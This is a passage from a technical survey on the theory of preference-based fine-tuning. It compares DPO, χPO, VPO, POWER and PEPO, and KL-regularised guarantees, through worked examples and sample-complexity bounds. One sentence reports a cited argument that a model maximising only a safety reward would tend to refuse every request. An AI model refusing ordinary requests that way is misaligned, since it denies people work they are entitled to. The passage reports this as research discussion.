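Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula in reverse. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves an objective that contains only the policy:

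$$\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it still fits a reward implicitly, and that reward can be as wrong as an explicit one.

### How far each penalty lets a policy move

If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so the density ratio of the KL-regularised policy is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. The ratio comes close to this limit when the only highly scored response is rare, because $Z(x)$ is then close to 1.

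With a chi-squared penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives a density ratio of $1 + (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$, or zero where this is negative. The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is never below zero, so the ratio is at most $1 + R/\beta$.

| $\beta$ (with $R = 1$) | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 |
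| 0.2 | 148 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |

The gap comes from the marginal penalty, which is the increase in the penalty per unit of probability added to a response. For a response with density ratio $M$, the marginal penalty is, apart from constants, $\beta \log M$ under KL and $\beta M$ under chi-squared. If the fitted reward overrates the response by $R$, the policy keeps adding probability to it until the marginal penalty reaches $R$.

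A dataset of $n$ comparisons usually contains no response much rarer than one in $n$. The KL penalty keeps the policy away from such responses only if $e^{R/\beta}$ is at most about $n$, so $\beta$ must be at least about $R/\log n$. With $R = 1$, this minimum is 0.11 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.07 for a million, so a hundred times as much data allows a penalty only about a third weaker.

### Four responses and a reward fitted the wrong way round

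Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. A safe response with reward 0.5 makes up half of the data. A good response with reward 1 and a bad response with reward 0 each make up $1/(2n)$ of the data, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. A filler response with reward 0 makes up the rest. With $n = 10$, the shares are 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4.

The reward class contains only the true function and a copy that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. The chance that neither of these responses appears among the 20 in the dataset is $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. If neither appears, both functions fit the data equally well, since they agree on the safe and filler responses, and the example assumes that the learner picks the wrong one.

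With $\beta = 1/(2\ln 10) \approx 0.217$, $e^{\hat r/\beta} = 100^{\hat r}$, which is 10 for the safe response, 100 for the bad one and 1 for the others. The products of these values and the shares are 5, 5, 0.05 and 0.4, which add up to 10.45. The KL-regularised policy, which is what DPO returns in this example, therefore gives the bad response $5/10.45 \approx 48\%$ of the time.

χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a chi-squared penalty with a KL term added. Its density ratio $z$ solves $z + \ln z = \hat r/\beta - c$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $c \approx 0.614$, and the ratios are 1.372 for the safe response, 2.920 for the bad one and 0.373 for the other two. The check is $0.5 \times 1.372 + 0.05 \times 2.920 + 0.45 \times 0.373 \approx 1$.

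| Response | Share of data | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.8% | 68.6% |
| Good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 47.8% | 14.6% |
| Filler | 40% | 0 | 0 | 3.8% | 14.9% |

The DPO policy's true value is $0.5 \times 0.478 + 0.005 \approx 0.244$, which is 0.26 below the value of always giving the safe response. The χPO policy's value is $0.5 \times 0.686 + 0.019 \approx 0.362$, which is 0.14 below. The reference policy's value is 0.30, so with the same wrong reward, DPO has made the model worse and χPO has made it better.

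The example also reproduces a known oddity of DPO. The dataset contains only the safe and filler responses, yet DPO lowers the probability of both.

### Whether a better β rescues DPO

An upper bound on DPO's suboptimality depends on coverage of every policy. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give it in the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,R^2 e^{4R}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi} C_1^\pi\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

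with suboptimality measured after subtracting the KL penalty. The same all-policy bound appears as an intermediate step in the proof for χPO. The evidence that DPO actually fails comes from examples.

The four-response example alone does not settle whether χPO outperforms DPO, because DPO does much better with a larger $\beta$. At $n = 10$, DPO's lowest suboptimality against the safe response is 0.16, at $\beta \approx 0.56$, and χPO's is 0.13, at $\beta \approx 0.14$. At $n = 10{,}000$, DPO's suboptimality is 0.25 at $\beta = 1/(2\ln n)$ but 0.01 at twice that value.

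For this reason Huang and colleagues use a second construction with two equally common prompts. On the first prompt, a safe response has a tiny reward, $\ln 2/(2\ln n)$, and the other responses have reward zero. The second prompt is the one above. A $\beta$ large enough to avoid the bad response on the second prompt is too large to pick out the slightly better response on the first. If ties again break the wrong way, then with probability at least 0.06 DPO loses at least $1/16$ when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\ln n)$ and at least $\ln 2/(16 \ln n)$ when it is above.

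The χPO bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ on the same problem, so χPO does better once there is enough data. But the logarithmic bound is small, at 0.0047 for $n = 10{,}000$ and 0.0031 for a million. The construction proves that DPO learns slowly, but not that its losses are large at a well-chosen $\beta$.

Rashidinejad and Tian object that DPO changes the policy here without any samples of the rare responses, which gradient training would not do. This objection is correct if each response has its own parameter. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on some changes the scores of others. The two-function class is a crude model of this effect.

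### Why the chi-squared penalty measures uncertainty

The argument for χPO depends on a lemma about how far accuracy on the data carries over to another policy. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps over pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which also generated the data. For any policy $\pi$, the lemma says that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big|\hat g(x,a,b) - g^\star(x,a,b)\big|\Big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\big(1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C_1^\pi}.$$

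The proof is the Cauchy–Schwarz step used earlier for single responses. No such inequality holds for the KL divergence. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.60, the coefficient is 101, so the error can grow tenfold.

Recall that the suboptimality splits into a comparator error and a learned-policy error. When the learner maximises the fitted reward minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$, the comparator's penalty adds to the first error and the learned policy's penalty reduces the second. What remains of the second is at most

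$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1^{\hat\pi}} - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C_1^{\hat\pi} - 1\big) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

The left side is a downward parabola in $\sqrt{C_1^{\hat\pi}}$, so its maximum does not depend on the learned policy. FREEHAND removes the learned policy's error by keeping the true reward in its confidence set. Here the penalty grows faster than the error it must offset.

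### χPO and its guarantee

Turning the chi-squared penalty into a one-step method like DPO requires reading the reward off the policy. A pure chi-squared penalty prevents this because it can set probabilities to exactly zero. In the four-response example, at the same $\beta$, it gives 80% to the safe response, 20% to the bad one and nothing to the other two, and a zero doesn't reveal how low the reward was. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the sum $D_{\chi^2} + D_{\text{KL}}$. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and the reward becomes $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, with the link function

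$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

χPO is the DPO objective with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm:

$$\hat\pi_{\chi\text{PO}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\left(\text{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The clip limits the difference to $[-2R, 2R]$. For large ratios, $\phi(z)$ is close to $z$, so the density ratio grows linearly with the implicit reward instead of exponentially.

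χPO is pessimistic even though its objective contains no explicit penalty. A further lemma shows that every policy with positive probabilities maximises an implicit reward, equal to $\beta\phi$ of the policy's own density ratio, minus the mixed penalty. This holds for the χPO policy, so the parabola argument applies to it.

The theorem makes two assumptions besides Bradley-Terry preferences and data from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The class $\Pi$ must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty, and no policy in $\Pi$ may have an implicit reward gap larger than some number $V$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all comparators at once,

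$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_1^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C_1^{\pi^\star} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is the error in the comparator's estimated reward. The second is bias, which grows with $\beta$ because a strong penalty holds the policy near the reference even when the comparator is better. The third is overoptimization, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

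The second assumption limits every density ratio in $\Pi$ to about $V/\beta$, so the class already satisfies all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues answer that the condition follows from the penalty, since the policy they need in the class satisfies it. Using the condition as an all-policy bound would also give a weaker result for a well-covered comparator, with error of order $\sqrt{1/(\beta n)} + \beta$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ at best, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ from the theorem.

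The published constants are large. With $R = 1$, $V = 2$, a comparator coefficient of 2, only two policies in the class and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing a suboptimality of 0.1 requires about 745 million comparisons, even with the best $\beta$. One step of the proof also uses $D_{\text{KL}} \le D_{\chi^2}$, which needs a factor of 2 on the right under this definition of $D_{\chi^2}$, but the correction only changes the constants. The theorem is much more informative about how the required number of comparisons scales than about how many labels a developer should buy.

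A two-step version first fits an explicit reward model, then maximises the learned reward under a chi-squared penalty. This avoids $V$, because a developer can clip an explicit reward to its known range. The penalty replaces the density ratio with $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi)$, which never exceeds $1/\eta$, so a few extreme ratios can't dominate an average over sampled prompts. The bound has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts grows, and these prompts are easy to collect.

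### The best strength depends on an unknown coefficient

Let $s = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, and let $C$ be the comparator's coefficient. The bound is then $s\sqrt{C} + \beta C + s^2/\beta$. Setting $\beta = s/\sqrt{C}$ minimises it, giving $3s\sqrt{C}$. A developer who doesn't know $C$ can set $\beta = s$, which gives $s(\sqrt{C} + C + 1)$.

For large $C$ this is the squared dependence mentioned earlier, but the loss is smaller when $C$ is small. If we keep all three terms with these unit constants, the untuned setting needs 2.2 times as much data at $C = 10$ and 14 times as much at $C = 100$.

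Huang and colleagues also prove that, when a reward class generates the policies, a single value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate for every comparator. They don't know how to find this value from data, because it depends on each policy's coefficient and true value. Comparing models trained with several values of $\beta$ would require new judgements of their responses, which the offline problem doesn't allow.

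### DPO with a supervised term

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KL penalty but changes how the learner fits the reward. It chooses the reward that minimises the negative log-likelihood plus $\alpha J^\star(r)$, where $J^\star(r)$ is the highest KL-regularised value that any policy can reach under $r$. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, VPO therefore favours one with a lower $J^\star(r)$.

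The extra term turns into something simple. For the policy $\pi_r$ that is optimal under $r$, the quantity $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the same value for every response to a prompt, so its average is the same under any distribution of responses. Averaging over $\pi_r$ gives $J^\star(r)$. Averaging over a fixed calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, with rewards shifted so that their mean under it is zero, gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Penalising $J^\star(r)$ therefore means adding

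$$\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid x)\big]$$

to the DPO objective. This is ordinary supervised training on responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which can be the preferred responses in the dataset. Another group, Liu and others, arrived at nearly the same objective in 2024, and the literature calls this family DPO+SFT, for supervised fine-tuning.

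VPO picks a reward and then the best policy for it, so it takes a minimum over rewards of a maximum over policies. A pessimistic learner, such as the penalised form of FREEHAND, takes a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards. The two orders agree, and VPO is pessimistic in this sense, if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The class of linear rewards is convex, but the class of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally is not.

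In the four-response example, the true reward and its swapped copy give exactly the same value, so the supervised term cannot distinguish them. DPO+SFT can therefore return the same policy as DPO, which puts 48% of its probability on the bad response. Huang and colleagues prove this for every $\alpha$ in their two-prompt construction.

If the class also contained the average of the two functions, VPO would choose it and give the safe response 78% of the time, with a suboptimality of only 0.03. The average gives the good and bad responses 0.5 each, fits the data equally well, and predicts a value of 0.40, compared with 0.51 for the other two. A learner that picks the policy with the highest worst-case value finds the same policy even with only the original two functions in the class, because a policy that favours one rare response does badly under the function that rates the other more highly.

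The theorem for VPO assumes linear rewards, so the counterexample does not contradict it. But its bound still includes $\kappa_{\mathcal{D}}$, a feature-based coefficient comparing the learned policy with $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Cen and colleagues bound $\kappa_{\mathcal{D}}$ by $4/(\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}) + 1/n)$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}})$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$. If the comparisons leave any feature direction uncovered, this upper bound is $4n$ and the guarantee is vacuous. Although the comparator's term resembles single-policy coverage, the theorem doesn't establish that such coverage is enough. For general reward classes, Huang and colleagues report that Liu and others prove a single-policy guarantee, but for the policy that takes the maximum first, which is harder to compute.

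### Data from a model other than the reference

The arguments for the chi-squared penalty assumed that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Developers often use comparisons of other models' responses instead. The divergence from the reference model then doesn't measure how well the data cover the learned policy, since a response can be common under the reference model and almost absent from the data.

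Rashidinejad and Tian construct such a case with three responses. The data cover the best response well and contain a single comparison with a poor one, which the poor response can win by chance, as in the earlier case where the greedy learner fails. The initial model gives each response with probability 1/3, so even a policy that always gives the poor response has a density ratio of only 3, and penalties on distance from the initial model stay small. With probability at least 10%, DPO does worse than the best policy in the class by more than 0.15, whatever its $\beta$. The same holds for χPO with $\beta$ up to 1/3. This is consistent with the χPO theorem because the theorem's assumption about the data fails here.

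Their own method, POWER, drops the reference policy. It maximises a worst-case reward, as FREEHAND does in penalised form, and adds a weighted entropy, $-\sum_a w(a)\,\pi(a \mid x)\log\pi(a \mid x)$, in place of the KL term. Weighting each response by the inverse of its length keeps this entropy from growing in proportion to length. With data from any source and a reward class that contains the true reward, the suboptimality is at most of the order of

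$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\big(C_r^2 + 1\big)\,(1 + e^R)^2\,\iota + H_w(\pi^\star)\Big),$$

where $C_r$ is the reward-difference coefficient from the section on pairs, $H_w$ is the weighted entropy of the comparator, and $\iota$ depends on the size of the class and on $\delta$. The recommended settings do not require knowing $C_r$. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with $C_r^4$, whereas FREEHAND's grows with $C_r^2$. When the baseline is also the data distribution, $C_r^2$ is at most $(C_1 - 1)/2$, so POWER scales in the same way as χPO with an untuned $\beta$.

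The practical form of POWER is again one training objective, a length-normalised DPO loss plus a supervised term on preferred responses. Rashidinejad and Tian derive it by exchanging the maximum and the minimum under regularity conditions on the reward class, so the doubt about convexity applies to POWER as well. With equal weights, the four-response example produces the same tie between the true reward and its swapped copy. But on their three-response example, the one-step form finds the best policy in the class for every $\beta$, provided the weight on the supervised term is above $4.7/(n - 4.7)$ for $n$ comparisons, or 0.05 when $n = 100$.

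A single-policy guarantee also does not protect a good initial model that the data cover poorly. In a second example, the initial model is already the best in the class, but its most likely response is rare in the data and loses its comparisons there by chance. POWER then returns a policy that is suboptimal by more than 0.2, and DPO, χPO (for $\beta$ up to 1) and DPO+SFT return policies that are suboptimal by more than 0.1. Rashidinejad and Tian respond by updating the preference labels during training, so that the gradient on rarely compared pairs vanishes before the policy has moved far. Their theorem for this method covers only one pair of responses in isolation and does not bound suboptimality.

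### PEPO: pessimism from disagreement

If nobody knows the probabilities with which the data's responses arose, a learner can still estimate its uncertainty by splitting the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train $L$ policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each response:

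$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell \le L}\; \tilde\pi^\ell(a \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The factor with $\zeta^\ell(x)$ uses the responses in the other parts of the dataset to put the implicit rewards of the different policies on a common level. The method is called PEPO.

Each policy trains on a DPO loss with a small shift. In the analysis, the shift lowers the estimated gap as if the response had lost two more comparisons. The estimated gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.29 for a response that won 80 of 100 comparisons, but from infinity to $-0.69$ for one that won its only comparison.

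Taking the minimum works because at least one policy is likely to underestimate any given response. If each does so independently with probability at least 1/4, the chance that none does is at most $(3/4)^L$. The theorem uses $L = 3.5\,\ln(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)$, rounded up, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. For one prompt, four responses and $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is 21, and $(3/4)^{21}$ is about 0.002. Making $L$ larger than necessary is harmful because each policy is trained on less data. The language-model experiments use two or three policies.

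Summing the minimum over all possible responses is infeasible for a language model, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. The less the policies' distributions overlap on a prompt, the longer this takes.

With suboptimality measured after subtracting the KL penalty, the theorem bounds it by the order of

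$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1^{\pi^\star}\, e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. The bound has the better dependence on the coefficient, and no setting requires the developer to know it. But the proof covers only the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own parameter. The square of the number of possible responses makes the figure meaningless for language models.

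Barla and colleagues compare this with χPO in the same tabular case. With an untuned $\beta$, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C_1^2\, e^{4R}|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|$. (They print $e^{2R}$, but squaring the suboptimality bound gives $e^{4R}$.) Ignoring the reward factors, PEPO needs fewer comparisons than χPO only if the comparator's coefficient exceeds the number of responses.

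### What each method needs

| Method | Comparisons needed grow with | Source of the data | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | largest $C_1$ of any policy in the class | may differ from the reference | class contains the KL-regularised optimum |
| χPO, tuned $\beta$ | $C_1$ of the comparator | the reference policy | class contains the optimum under the mixed penalty; bounded implicit rewards |
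| χPO, untuned $\beta$ | $C_1^2$ | the reference policy | the same |
| VPO | feature coefficients of the comparator and the learned policy | may differ from the reference | linear rewards |
| POWER | $C_r^4$ | may differ from the reference | class contains the true reward; regularity conditions for the one-step form |
| PEPO | $C_1 \times \lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^2$ | unknown | a separate parameter for every response |

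The dependence on the concentrability coefficient is less certain for DPO+SFT with general rewards, because Barla and colleagues give it as the fourth power in one place and the square in another.

They describe a DPO-like method that handles both general policy classes and an unknown data distribution as an open question, since χPO allows general policy classes and PEPO allows an unknown distribution, but neither does both. POWER comes closer to doing both than this suggests. Its theorem allows a general reward class and doesn't require the data's probabilities, only samples of preferred responses for the baseline. It still falls short because its guarantee is for the max-min problem, and the objective used in training is equivalent to that problem only under conditions that neural networks may not satisfy.

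## When the goal itself is KL-regularised

When success is measured by true reward, the KL penalty does not reliably protect a learner from poorly covered responses. Yet several papers since 2025 prove that learners with a KL penalty succeed under single-policy coverage, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples for a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ instead of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ that the standard theory requires. These results don't conflict, mainly because the newer papers count the KL penalty as part of the goal when they measure suboptimality. Their methods also use a pessimistic reward estimate, which DPO lacks.

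### Two ways to score the same policy

The earlier guarantees mostly concern the true reward $J(\pi)$. The newer ones concern

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $\beta$ is part of the problem and not a setting that the learner may tune. (Many of these papers write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$.) The best policy by this measure is the regularised optimum, $\pi^\star_\beta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^\star/\beta}$.

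Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, the reference policy gives B 10% of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Policy | Chance of B | True reward | True reward lost | $J_\beta$ | Regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 100% | 1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Regularised optimum | 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

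Always giving B is perfect by true reward, but it scores worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged once the penalty counts.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the regularised goal is closer to what developers want, because a language model must stay diverse and faithful to its training, and a policy that only maximised a safety reward would tend to refuse every request. This argument is good if the penalty stands for qualities that the reward leaves out. If developers add the penalty only because they distrust the fitted reward, then true reward is still the goal, and a policy can have a small regularised loss but a large loss in true reward, as the reference policy shows.

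### The earlier pessimistic method

Xiong and colleagues gave an offline guarantee for this goal with comparison data and linear rewards. Their method, Offline GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback), fits the reward by maximum likelihood and comes in two versions. One chooses the policy that maximises the estimated $J_\beta$ minus a multiple of its own $C_{\text{lin}}$, the feature-based coefficient for differences. The other lowers each response's reward according to how far its features lie from the baseline's in directions the data cover poorly, then applies the formula for $\pi^\star_\beta$ to the lowered rewards.

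When the KL penalty applies to whole policies, the guarantee is essentially that of Zhu and colleagues, with the penalty subtracted from both policies' values. The regularised loss against any comparator $\pi$ in the class grows with $\kappa\,C_{\text{lin}}^{\pi}$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the method needs single-policy coverage and on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach a regularised loss of $\varepsilon$.

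The version that lowers individual rewards has a weaker bound because it averages the distances of single responses instead of taking the distance of their average. In the earlier example with response lengths 1 and 2 and B making up 10% of the data, the coefficient of the data's own policy is 0.42 in this version and 0 in the version that penalises whole policies. So only the version that penalises whole policies guarantees a result no worse than the baseline policy. But Xiong and colleagues point out that lowered rewards are much easier to use, since a developer can pass them to a standard training algorithm.

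### Why the error enters squared

The standard pessimistic proof cannot do better than $1/\varepsilon^2$. If $\hat g$ is a reward estimate that never exceeds $r^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ maximises the regularised objective under $\hat g$, the proof gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}\big[r^\star - \hat g\big].$$

The proof does not use the penalty's shape because the KL terms cancel, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. The remaining error is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

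The KL divergence is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. The regularised objective therefore has a single rounded peak, and a policy near the peak loses an amount proportional to its squared distance from it. The true reward has no rounded peak because it is linear in the policy's probabilities.

For one prompt, let $F(g) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{g/\beta}]$, which is the highest regularised value under a reward $g$. The derivative of $F$ at $g$ is the policy $\pi_g$ that achieves this value. Substituting the formula for $\pi_g$ into $J_\beta$ gives

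$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_g) = F(r^\star) - F(g) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}[r^\star - g].$$

The right-hand side is the gap between $F$ and its tangent at $g$. By Taylor's theorem the first-order terms cancel, leaving

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_g) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\text{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(g - r^\star\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[(g - r^\star)^2\big],$$

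where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for some reward $\gamma g + (1-\gamma) r^\star$ between the estimate and the truth. Zhao and colleagues use the looser form on the right.

If two equally common responses have the same true reward and $\beta = 0.5$, overrating one by 0.1 makes the policy choose it 55% of the time and lowers the regularised objective by 0.0025. Overrating it by 0.2 lowers the objective by 0.0098, about four times as much. A learner that simply picks the response with the higher estimate can lose nearly 0.1 or 0.2 in true reward, if the overrated response is worse by just under that amount. The squared reward error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the regularised loss does too.

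The remaining difficulty is that the error is averaged over $\pi_\gamma$, which depends on the data through $g$. In 2024 Heyang Zhao and others obtained the $1/\varepsilon$ rate by requiring the data to cover every policy.

Zhao and colleagues remove this requirement with pessimism. If $\hat g$ never exceeds $r^\star$, the error $\Delta = \hat g - r^\star$ is zero or negative everywhere. Moving $\gamma$ from 0 towards 1 shifts probability away from the most underrated responses, and those are the ones with the largest squared error. In symbols, the average squared error changes at the rate

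$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^3] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta]\Big) \;\le\; 0.$$

The bracket is the covariance of $\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$, which cannot be positive when $\Delta$ is never positive. The average is therefore largest at $\gamma = 0$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the regularised optimum. The loss is then at most $\frac1\beta \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}[\Delta^2]$, so the data need to cover only the regularised optimum.

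### The result for comparisons

Zhao and colleagues prove the main theorem for numerical scores and then extend it to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with both responses drawn independently from the reference policy. The learner fits $\bar g$ by maximum likelihood, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward, and applies the formula for $\pi^\star_\beta$. The comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, but this constant doesn't affect the policy the formula gives, so the squared-error argument still applies.

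The penalty for a response is proportional to $D(x,a)$. Its square is the largest squared disagreement between two functions in the reward class about that response, after the best shift for the prompt, divided by the variance of their disagreement on the data. Write $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ for the average of $D^2(x,a)$ under the regularised optimum. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner reaches a regularised loss of $\varepsilon$, for small enough $\varepsilon$, with

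$$n \;\approx\; \frac{D^2_{\pi^\star}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\kappa$ is at most about 5 and disappears into the constant. The theorem's statement also allows the worst-case density ratio $C_\infty^{\pi^\star_\beta}$ in place of $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ where that is smaller, but the written proof carries only $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ through to the end.

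A lower bound shows that some problems require on the order of $C_\infty^{\pi^\star_\beta}\log|\mathcal{R}|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons, so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. The two bounds use different coefficients, and in general neither can be bounded in terms of the other. With scores and linear rewards, Zhao and colleagues construct a three-response case in which the density ratio is arbitrarily large while $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ stays below 12, because the rare response's features are the sum of the other two responses' features. For neural networks, a developer can only approximate $D$ by heuristics, and the theorem does not cover the approximation.

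### The coefficient of the regularised optimum

Single-policy coverage in these theorems means coverage of $\pi^\star_\beta$, not of the policy with the highest true reward. The earlier bound on density ratios under a KL penalty, which is $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, applies to $\pi^\star_\beta$. So the coefficient is finite whenever the reference policy generated the data, even if the best response is extremely rare, as it would be if B made up only 0.1% of the data in the example above.

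| $\beta$ | Chance of B under the regularised optimum | Largest density ratio | True reward lost by the regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 7.3 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 129 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 957 | 0.04 |
| 0 (true reward) | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the coefficient is small because the target gives little probability to the best response, so its small size is not evidence of good data.

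The coefficients of the regularised and unregularised optimal policies can differ even as the penalty vanishes. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) considers responses that tie for best. Suppose that ten responses are equally common in the data and four tie for best. A policy that always gives one of the four has a coefficient of 10. The regularised optimum spreads its probability over all four however small $\beta$ is, so its coefficient tends to 2.5. The smaller coefficient does not make the learning problem easier, and the bound reflects this through an extra factor for the number of responses.

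### What happens as the penalty shrinks

Ji and colleagues settle the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for numerical scores when each of $S$ prompts has $A$ possible responses with unrelated rewards. If $C$ is the worst-case density ratio of the regularised optimum, the best achievable regularised loss is of the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\; \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\}.$$

The fast rate applies while $\beta$ is above about $\sqrt{SAC/n}$. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, $C = 5$ and 5 million scores, the threshold is about 0.03. Ignoring constants, the loss is 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$ and levels off at 0.03 once $\beta$ falls below the threshold. The number of samples needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ scales as $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ at the fast rate and $1/\varepsilon^2$ at the slow rate, so the fast rate helps only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the penalty strength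 $\beta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern when the penalty is the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

This is why the fast rate gives no shortcut to a guarantee on true reward. For any comparator $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

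To make the left side as small as $\varepsilon$ by this route, $\beta$ must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ becomes $1/\varepsilon^2$ again. The coefficient is also still that of the regularised optimum $\pi^\star_\beta$. If a rare response is slightly better than a common one, a small $\beta$ makes $\pi^\star_\beta$ favour the rare response, and the bound gets worse even for someone who only wants to match the common one.

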